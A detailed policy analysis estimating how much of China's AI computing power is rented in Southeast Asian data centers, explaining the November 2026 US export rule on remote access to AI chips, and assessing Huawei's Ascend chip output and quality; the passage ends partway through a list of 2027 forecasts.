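The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent by 2027. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, quotes these figures and adds that two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Multiplying the two gives the region's share for 2026:

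0.23 × 2/3 ≈ 0.15

By this calculation, about 15 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies is in Southeast Asia, and the share would reach 21 percent in 2027. Garcia Herrero does not say whether the two-thirds figure refers to chips, megawatts or money. Rental demand could also include contracts for chips that operators have not yet installed. But Zakaria found that clusters in Southeast Asia contain especially advanced chips, so the region might have more than two-thirds of the rented computing power.

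Other estimates of the rented share give higher results with the same two-thirds.

| Basis | Rented abroad, as a share of China's total | Southeast Asia's share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 23% | 15% |
| Institute for Progress, 2027 | 32% | 21% |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 36% | 24% |
| King, using ChinaTalk's figure for rentals | at least 44% | about 30% or more |

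These estimates differ mainly in how many chips they assume China owns. King calculates that 1 million rented H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by at least 80 percent, which means Chinese companies own no more than about 1.3 million. Zakaria's figure is 1.8 million. If 1 million rented chips are 23 percent of the total, as the Institute for Progress figure implies, the total is about 4.3 million and Chinese companies own about 3.3 million. Chinese companies have added chips since the spring, but going from 1.8 million to 3.3 million in the same year would require very fast growth.

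Comparisons of national computing capacity don't settle the question, because they measure different things. Li (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted the engineer Wu Hequan as saying that China has 21 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 46 percent (*China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, including many machines unsuitable for training large models. King projected that Chinese companies would own less than 5 percent as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026.

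### Why megawatts are not chips

Most estimates for the hubs are in megawatts of data-center capacity. Garcia Herrero finds that 32 percent of live capacity in the four countries is linked to China through known owners or tenants. She could not identify the tenants of almost another third, and if all of them were Chinese, the figure would be 63 percent. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45 percent is linked to China.

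Her figure for Malaysia fits an industry estimate that Teoh reported on November 13, 2026, that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. It also fits the ownership of the buildings. The trade outlet BeBeez reported that two operators, Bridge and DayOne, had 61 percent of Malaysia's built capacity in December 2024, and Garcia Herrero says both are tied to China mainly through ByteDance. Contracted capacity, some of which is not yet built, is much larger. In the Johor market alone, customers had signed for over 2.3 gigawatts by the summer of 2026, up from less than 0.4 at the end of 2023, according to research cited by Wallstreetcn.

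None of these percentages is a share of AI chips. A data center can be linked to China through its owner even if its tenants are not Chinese. A Chinese tenant may also fill a hall with ordinary servers for online shopping or video storage. These servers draw power but contain no advanced AI chips.

Even data centers built for AI get very different amounts of computing power from a megawatt. At the end of 2024, DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor had about 34,000 H100-equivalents on 50 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. By October 2026 it had about 584,000 on 473 megawatts. Its computing power grew 17-fold while its electricity use grew about ninefold, because Nvidia's newer chips do more work per watt. In Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus with Huawei chips, possibly belonging to ByteDance, that has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts. Nusajaya now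 has about 1,230 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than twice as many as the Chinese site.

People also mean different things by a data center's megawatts. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computers need, according to Epoch AI's guide to AI data centers. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

Half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts is 700 megawatts. If all of it went to AI chips, it would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents at Nusajaya's 2024 rate, or 860,000 at its present rate. Both numbers would be a sixth to a third lower if the 1.4 gigawatts includes cooling, and lower still if some halls hold ordinary servers. Two-thirds of Zakaria's figure for rented chips, which covers all of Southeast Asia, is about 680,000. The estimates are compatible, but capacity figures alone are not enough to estimate the number of chips to within a factor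 of two.

The same conversion affects estimates of China's own chip stock. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the Nusajaya rates, that would be 1 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with 452,000 in Zakaria's count. If SemiAnalysis is right, the region's share of Chinese computing power is closer to 15 percent than to 30.

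### One cluster and a year of purchases

The region looks much more important than 15 percent when one cluster there is compared with what China acquires in a year. A forecaster expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. (A B300-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia B300.) The forecaster also expected the largest cluster that ByteDance and Oracle share, a rented one in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents that summer. That is nearly 80 percent of the computing power China was expected to acquire in the whole year.

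This does not contradict the 15 percent. The 320,000 includes only chips that China would add in 2026, and it excludes rented chips because the customer never owns them. The 250,000 is the total number of chips in the cluster, including any that Oracle installed earlier. Finding the cluster's share of China's computing power requires comparing it with everything Chinese companies own or rent, including what they acquired in previous years.

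A B300 has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 250,000 of them equal about 625,000 H100-equivalents. That is 22 percent of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, or about 15 percent if the total is 4.3 million. Even with the larger total, this one cluster would make up the region's entire 15 percent share, without counting any computing power from Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance's other suppliers. The 15 percent estimate is therefore more likely too low than too high, unless the cluster is smaller than expected or also serves other customers.

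Some evidence suggests that the cluster exists at about this size. The 584,000 H100-equivalents at Nusajaya equal about 230,000 B300s, and BeBeez reports that DayOne works with Oracle to serve ByteDance. However, Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya, and the match in size does not prove that this is the Oracle cluster.

Among other reported deals, Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance would add between 80,000 and 90,000 H100-equivalents to the regional total. Tencent's 100,000 chips from Oracle are harder to convert because neither company has said which model they are. They would add about 32,000 H100-equivalents if they were old A100s and as many as 250,000 if they were B200s. Together with Nusajaya, these deals come to between 700,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents, assuming Nusajaya mainly serves Chinese customers, the deals do not overlap and the operators have installed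 all the chips.

China's own purchases are uncertain as well. The forecast assumed that legally imported H200s, which are more powerful than the H100 but older than Blackwell, would make up about 60 percent of the 320,000 B300-equivalents. King reported in May that US licenses capped H200s at 75,000 per customer, and the orders were still unconfirmed when Zakaria made his count. Without any H200s, China would acquire only about 130,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, and rented chips would make up a larger share of its total.

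### How much of it trains frontier models

Chinese companies train important models in the region. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models, and news reports identify the model families as Qwen and Doubao. Nobody has published the number of chips or the length of the training runs. The evidence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker because it depends on the White House accusation that the company used chips in Thailand, probably for training.

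Some training also happens in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for sale in China. VNET says its Inner Mongolian campus, which has Huawei chips, handles work related to training.

Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use overseas chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. In an exchange ChinaTalk published below the article, a reader objected that latency between China and a foreign data center should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. Zakaria agreed about the data restrictions but maintained that latency was a real problem.

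Engineers in Shenzhen can train a model on chips in Johor despite the latency. A signal takes at least 25 milliseconds to travel between the two cities and back through optical fiber. That delay would severely slow a training run with half its chips in each city, because the chips exchange results constantly. But if all the chips are in Johor, the engineers only have to send instructions and check on progress. The data restrictions matter most for systems that learn from the behavior of Chinese users, such as video recommendations, and less for a language model that learns mainly from public text and code.

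The best available figure for training is Corvino's estimate of China's total needs. He started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and increased them by half, because he thinks Chinese labs understate what they use. He then estimated how many training runs of various sizes China's large labs, smaller labs and state bodies carry out in a year, including failed experiments. The total was 298 million H100-hours. If training chips run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, each supplies about 2,336 hours, and China needs 128,000 of them.

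Corvino's estimate implies that China needs far fewer chips for training than its companies rent. If all the chips at Nusajaya ran at 80 percent utilization for a year, they would supply about 4 billion H100-hours, nearly 14 times his figure for all Chinese training. Either most of the rented chips in Southeast Asia are used for something other than training, or Chinese companies train far more than he assumed.

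Both are probably true to some extent. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and even with Corvino's adjustment, training it took only about a seventh as many chip-hours as training Meta's Llama 3.1. Corvino's figure for the whole country would be enough for about 10 training runs of Llama's size, which looks low for a year in which Chinese companies released models as large as Kimi K3.

But Chinese companies also have good reasons to use chips abroad for inference. People in China pay little for chatbots and other text services, so foreign users have become the main source of growth for Chinese labs, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A data center in Malaysia is a convenient place to serve them. Of the 237,000 H100-equivalents used for inference across China, Corvino assigns 30,000 to recommending videos and products and 50,000 to business customers,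 though he is unsure of both figures.

Inference is also growing quickly. If it grew fivefold during 2026 and training stayed the same, training's share of Corvino's minimum stock would fall from 23 percent to about 6 percent.

The hubs could matter a great deal for frontier training even if most of the chips there do other work. Corvino notes that training needs China's best chips, and Zakaria found many of the most advanced ones in Southeast Asia. If companies used only a fifth of the region's roughly 680,000 H100-equivalents for training, they would be using about 136,000. That is slightly more than Corvino thinks all of China needs, and enough for eight clusters the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1.

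## What the November 2026 rule requires

The November 2026 rule contains two license requirements, and a shipment can fall under one, both or neither. Under the data-center control, which applies worldwide, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5. Under the country control, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. This requirement applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips.

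The difference matters for Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan. Introl names the operator as Datasection, a Japanese company. Japan is not one of the five countries, so Datasection can import chips for its other customers as before, and it now has to deal with BIS only because of Tencent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the agency is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

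The rule also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations and restores the license requirements that applied to several dozen other countries before 2025. It also affects chip factories and packaging plants, which must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS allows them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips, and the hubs are now among those countries.

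### What triggers the data-center control

Under the rule, BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but it now asks what a data center will do with them before allowing them to move. This legal mechanism is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news digest, describes the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

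A supplier's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. As in BIS's earlier rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so avoiding the facts does not protect a supplier. If Nvidia received another order like Aolani's, it could hardly claim not to know who would use the chips. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has not necessarily broken the rule. BIS expects exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control.

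The control covers "direct or indirect access", so a Malaysian operator that rents its chips to a Singaporean reseller needs to consider the reseller's customers too. A Chinese company's local subsidiary counts as Chinese, as under the 2023 headquarters test.

The control also covers later changes of use. If an operator imports chips for Malaysian banks in 2026 and rents them to Tencent in 2027, the original sale was lawful, but the owner or operator needs a license for the change. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that holds the chips had no part in the original sale, so buying them secondhand doesn't avoid the rule.

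A supplier also cannot avoid the control by putting the chips into foreign equipment. US export rules often exempt foreign-made products in which American components make up only a small share of the value. Morrison Foerster explains that this *de minimis* exemption does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. BIS can therefore apply the rule to a server assembled in Taiwan or Malaysia because of the American chips inside. The rule covers chips, complete servers, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory on its own.

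Data centers in the United States fall outside the control. BIS says the control applies to data centers "wherever located", but a company needs the license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Buying a chip in Texas for a data center in Texas involves none of these. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

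### How large the 12 million TPP limit is

The data-center control applies when an operator provides Chinese-headquartered customers with access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The formula for one chip comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, for a calculation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Engineers count this as two operations, which explains the 2. If the result varies with bit length, the highest one counts. BIS ignores the faster speeds that manufacturers often advertise for data with many zeros.

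An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, counting each multiplication and addition separately. Its TPP is therefore:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips, or, calculated exactly, the 758th H100 brings the total over the limit.

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips with a TPP of about 40,000 each, or 2.88 million for the whole rack. An operator could rent four of these racks to Chinese customers, but a fifth would require a license. The chips in the later GB300 version are 50% faster with 4-bit numbers but no faster with 8-bit ones, which raises the rack's TPP to about 4.32 million. Two of these racks are below the limit and three are above it. Nvidia's speed ratings imply a TPP of 10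 to 14 million for a single rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, depending on whether one uses the rating for training or for inference. Unless BIS raises the limit, a single rack may soon exceed it.

The limit is small compared with the clusters Chinese companies have rented or planned to rent, and with the one Meta used in 2024.

| Cluster | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
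| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia (2,300 Blackwell chips) | 92 million | 8 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 (16,000 H100s) | 253 million | 21 |
| Tencent's rental from Datasection (15,000 Blackwell chips) | 600 million | 50 |
| Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance (36,000 B200s) | 1.3 to 1.4 billion | 108 to 120 |

The Oracle cluster that ByteDance uses would be more than 800 times the limit if it has reached its forecast size. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped a whole country's imports. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that a country could have doubled its quota of 790 million TPP by giving certain assurances to Washington. Aolani's cluster alone would have used most of the doubled quota.

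Chinese companies can still rent clusters just below the limit, which are big enough for experiments, for adapting existing models and for training a respectable model of the 2024 generation. Such a cluster, with 757 H100s, would take about five months to supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training V3. (DeepSeek used H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed but have slower links between chips.) It would take more than four and a half years to supply the roughly 31 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1, which is too slow for training frontier models.

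A Chinese company might also try to split its rentals among many operators. Twenty data centers with 700 H100s each would provide 14,000 chips, nearly as many as Meta used, and each would be below the limit. To prevent this, the rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. To train one model together, the twenty sites would have to exchange results constantly, and those links could make them count as one data center. Inference is easier to divide, so the company might assemble substantial inference capacity from unconnected sites without any of them needing a license.

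How to count several Chinese customers of the same operator is less clear. Suppose two unrelated companies rent 400 H100s each. Each uses about 6.3 million TPP, and together they use 12.7 million. BIS's preamble refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which might mean one customer at a time, while Morrison Foerster's description refers to "companies" and an aggregate threshold. A cautious operator would add up the computing power of all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and it lists the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for comments to BIS.

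### Recommendation systems and existing customers

The data-center control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS exempted them because it says the systems used by online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same national security threat as advanced AI models. The exception could greatly benefit ByteDance, which needs large numbers of chips to recommend videos on TikTok.

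The exception is hard to apply because recommendation systems and language models can run on the same chips. If ByteDance rents 10,000 H100s in Johor and uses all of them to recommend videos, the exception should cover it. If it switches 1,000 of them to training a language model, those alone have a TPP of 15.8 million, and the operator needs a license. An operator that sees only a customer's name and electricity use can't detect the switch. To rely on the exception safely, it would need some evidence of what the chips are doing, or at least a contract that limits their use and gives it the right to check.

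Many of these customers signed their contracts before the rule existed. A data center that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered customers before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that continues without one after that date will "face future export restrictions". The exception for recommender systems directly follows this requirement in the preamble, which suggests that the exception covers existing services too.

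For services already running, BIS threatens to cut off the operator's future supply, which is an unusual penalty. By contrast, exporting chips without a required license is a violation in itself, and the seller can face fines or prosecution. Losing future supply is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand or needs replacement parts, but less serious for one that has all the chips it wants and expects to run them for a few years with a single Chinese customer.

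The 90 days apply to services, not to new deliveries. Shipments already in transit on November 19 have a separate, conditional grace period until December 21, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That grace period does not cover goods that had been ordered but not yet shipped when the rule took effect.

### The country control

The 12 million TPP limit does not apply to shipments to the five countries, so even a Malaysian university that orders a few servers with advanced AI chips needs its supplier to get a license, unless a general license exception applies. BIS justifies this by saying that the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A license application requires the buyer to identify itself and its plans before the chips arrive, which should make it harder for a shell company to order servers and send them on to China.

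The exemption covers chips destined for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian company buying from Nvidia still needs a license, because the exemption depends on the buyer's nationality rather than the seller's. Companies from allied countries also need one, so a Japanese or French cloud operator in Johor would not be exempt. Oracle should qualify even where it leases its buildings from DayOne, because the chips are going to Oracle.

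The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says that it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule, and that they could face import restrictions, further license requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system. Foreign companies involved in evasion could be placed on the Entity List or temporarily lose access to US exports.

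Import restrictions could affect a country's exports to the United States, not just its trade in chips. BIS's summary does not specify how much evasion a government must overlook to be "tolerating" it. US officials could cite Malaysia's export permits for American AI chips as evidence of cooperation, or its lack of a disclosure rule for data centers as evidence of tolerance.

### Three data centers in Johor

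Three hypothetical operators in Johor show how the controls work together. All of them want to buy another 2,000 H100s.

| Data center | License for the new chips? | License to keep serving existing customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, no Chinese customers | Yes, under the country control | No |
| Same operator, renting 3,000 H100s to one Chinese company | Yes, under the country control, and under the data-center control if the new chips will serve that customer | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |
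| US cloud company, renting 3,000 H100s to one Chinese company | Yes, under the data-center control, if the new chips will serve that customer | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |

The rule affects even a Malaysian operator that has no Chinese customers and has done nothing the United States objects to. Before November 19, it could import chips freely. Now its supplier has to wait for a license for every order, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The operator can keep using its existing chips without a license, but it will need one if it later signs up a large Chinese customer.

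When the same operator rents 3,000 H100s to a Chinese customer, it provides about 47.5 million TPP, almost four times the limit. Before February 17, it can apply for a license, end the contract, or cut the customer back to 757 chips. Moving some of the chips to a second building doesn't help if the operator runs the two sites as one system. If the customer uses the chips only for recommendations, the operator doesn't need a license for that service. The new chips need a license in every case because they are going to Malaysia.

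The American company needs a license to keep renting 3,000 H100s to a Chinese company, but it can import chips for its other customers without one, as long as its supplier files the required reports. BIS says that "the license requirement for these five countries" will not apply to chips destined for US-headquartered companies, but it states no such exemption for data centers that serve Chinese-headquartered customers. Morrison Foerster likewise applies the exemption only to the country control.

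This third case matters most in practice because Oracle is in much the same position with ByteDance and Tencent. If the exemption had covered both controls, the largest known rentals in the region could have continued, and the rule would have mainly moved Chinese customers from Malaysian operators to American ones. As written, the rule gives American companies an advantage in serving all customers except Chinese ones.

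### How BIS will judge applications

BIS says it will review applications under the data-center control case by case, which in export licensing means with no presumption for or against approval. The rule's summary gives no equivalent standard for the country control, and it doesn't list the facts that would lead BIS to approve a Chinese rental.

On paper, this is more lenient than the policy for selling chips to the same customers. A January 2026 notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case review for some sales to users inside China, but only for chips with limited memory bandwidth and a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. Blackwell chips are far above that TPP limit. The notice also kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China. If ByteDance's Johor subsidiary applied to buy Blackwell chips, it would therefore face a presumption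 of denial, while a Malaysian operator that wanted to rent the same chips to ByteDance would start with no presumption either way.

The rule could end large Chinese rentals in the region or only put them under American supervision, depending on how BIS uses its discretion. BIS could approve a rental for a social media company's advertising business and refuse one for training language models. It could also effectively ban rentals by leaving applications undecided until the 90 days run out.

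By December 4, the Korean outlet Chosun Biz had reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four hubs, according to Nanos and colleagues. If the halt applied to every buyer, it went further than the rule, which lets American cloud companies keep importing chips for non-Chinese customers.

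## What Chinese-made chips can replace

The arguments for and against the November 2026 rule both depend on how many useful AI chips China can make. The scarcer those chips are, the more Chinese labs will struggle to replace the American ones they rent in the hubs, and the fewer Huawei will be able to spare for customers there. It is therefore hard to argue both that losing the region would cripple Chinese AI and that Huawei would soon take over the region's data centers, because a chip that serves Malaysian customers can't also train a model for Alibaba.

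The choice is less stark for small orders and undemanding work. A single government project may need only a few thousand chips, which Huawei could supply even in a year when its chips are scarce. A chip that is poor at training models can still be good enough to run them once they are trained.

### How good the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing power. Cambricon and several smaller companies make the rest. Huawei's main AI chips are the Ascend 910C, from 2025, and the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions.

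The two chip specifications that matter most are arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data from its memory. Processing a user's prompt is mostly arithmetic, but generating the reply requires fetching the model's weights from memory repeatedly, because the model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Leading chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed next to the processor.

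| Chip | First shipped | Peak arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

The comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic, except for the 910C, which has no 8-bit mode. The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 with 4-bit numbers, which only the newer chips support. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation.

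Huawei's newer chip is slower than its older one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggested that this was because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had illicitly made most or all of the earlier Ascend chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was struggling to match them. Huawei obtained the TSMC silicon through a shell company. A teardown of an Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which supports McGuire's explanation.

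Epoch AI thinks that Huawei made the 950's two processor dies smaller so that more of them would work. A standard approximation for the share of working dies is:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit of area, and A is the area of the die. If 70 percent of dies the size of a Huawei phone chip (137 square millimeters) work, then at the same defect rate about 18 percent of 910C dies (665 square millimeters) and 35 percent of 950 dies (400 square millimeters) would work. A wafer also holds more 950 dies than 910C dies, so Huawei would get about 3.3 times as many working 950 dies from each wafer.

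Garcia Herrero writes that the Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100. The 950DT's rated arithmetic speed is only 49 percent below the H100's, but chips rarely reach their rated speed, and Huawei's fall further short than Nvidia's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80 percent of the H100's. If the 950DT falls short of its rating by the same proportion, it performs about 38 percent as well as an H100, or 62 percent below it, which is within Garcia Herrero's range.

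Her range is therefore reasonable for the 950DT's arithmetic speed, but it doesn't describe leading Chinese chips in general. The 910C is only about 40 percent below the H100 in practice, and the 950DT has more memory bandwidth than an H100. None of these figures cover Cambricon's Siyuan 590, so they can't confirm that half of her claim. The H100 is also an old benchmark, and many of the chips Chinese companies rent in the hubs are newer. Against a B300, the 950DT is about 80 percent slower at 8-bit arithmetic before accounting for software.

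The Huawei chip's lower price narrows the gap for some work. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that mainly wants to run existing models might reasonably choose the 950DT if it could get one.

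### Connecting the chips, and the software

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 B300s in one rack. On paper, the CloudMatrix has the arithmetic power of about 300 H100s, and the Nvidia system has that of about 180. But each Nvidia chip can exchange data with the others in its system more than twice as fast as a 910C can.

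A larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips. It would equal about 4,100 H100s, so four of them would roughly match the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so distant chips share links that may become congested. Performance depends on whether the software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

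*China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to more than 370 customers. Huawei did not say how many chips each system contained, so the figure doesn't help estimate its chip output.

Software matters because developers describe a model in a general programming framework and rely on the chipmaker's software to turn that description into operations, divide the work among the chips and schedule the traffic between them. If the software does this badly, processors sit idle waiting for data. Software can make a large difference even on identical hardware. In one test on Nvidia racks, each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

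Nvidia's software, CUDA, has improved for years because leading AI companies kept finding its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, very few for a system meant to replace Nvidia's.

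US controls may help Huawei with this problem, because Chinese labs that have to use CANN will find its faults too. Epoch AI considers this a credible way for Huawei to catch up in software but thinks the process has barely begun. Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia chips, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

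### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans put its output at 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000.

The official estimate did not count a stockpile of 2.9 million processor dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Chinese companies had also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US restrictions on it took effect. The estimate may have been closer to what China could have made without foreign parts, but Huawei had those parts and used them.

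Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to make the same number of chips. The table converts each type of chip to H100-equivalents using the arithmetic speeds given earlier.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
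| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Other estimates are lower. In 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The forecaster who expected China to acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 thought only a quarter of them, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents, would be Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and counts each source of memory separately, but Epoch calls its figures for smuggled memory highly speculative.

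Even with an output of 880,000 H100-equivalents for the year, Huawei would need more than three-quarters of it to replace the roughly 680,000 that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Nvidia makes as much computing power in about two weeks as Huawei does in the whole year.

*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei's customers in China are already competing for its chips. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

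Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). But Jensen Huang had already said that Nvidia's business there had dropped to zero, as Tom's Hardware reported, so outselling Nvidia does not take many sales.

### What limits production

SMIC makes the processor dies. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies, so SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the main constraint. But phone and car chipmakers also want that capacity, and SMIC's wafers yield fewer working dies than TSMC's.

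SMIC's production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology. If Huawei had started extra wafers on the day the November 2026 rule took effect, the finished chips would arrive around July 2027, after the February deadline for operators to obtain licenses for their existing Chinese customers.

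Memory is the tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers. Because of the shortage, half of Huawei's 2026 chips are the 950PR, which uses slower memory and is best suited to processing prompts. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by November Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM.

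The shortage may get worse before it improves, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. Chips with Chinese memory accounted for at most about 500,000 of the year's 880,000 H100-equivalents, assuming all the slower memory was Chinese. Huawei therefore has to produce at least the other 380,000 with Chinese memory before its output can grow, unless smugglers supply more foreign memory.

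Forecasts for 2027 differ widely:

- McGuire's two scenarios have Huawei making 2 million or 4 million of the Ascend 950 in 2027, which would be about 1 million or 2 million H100-equivalents.
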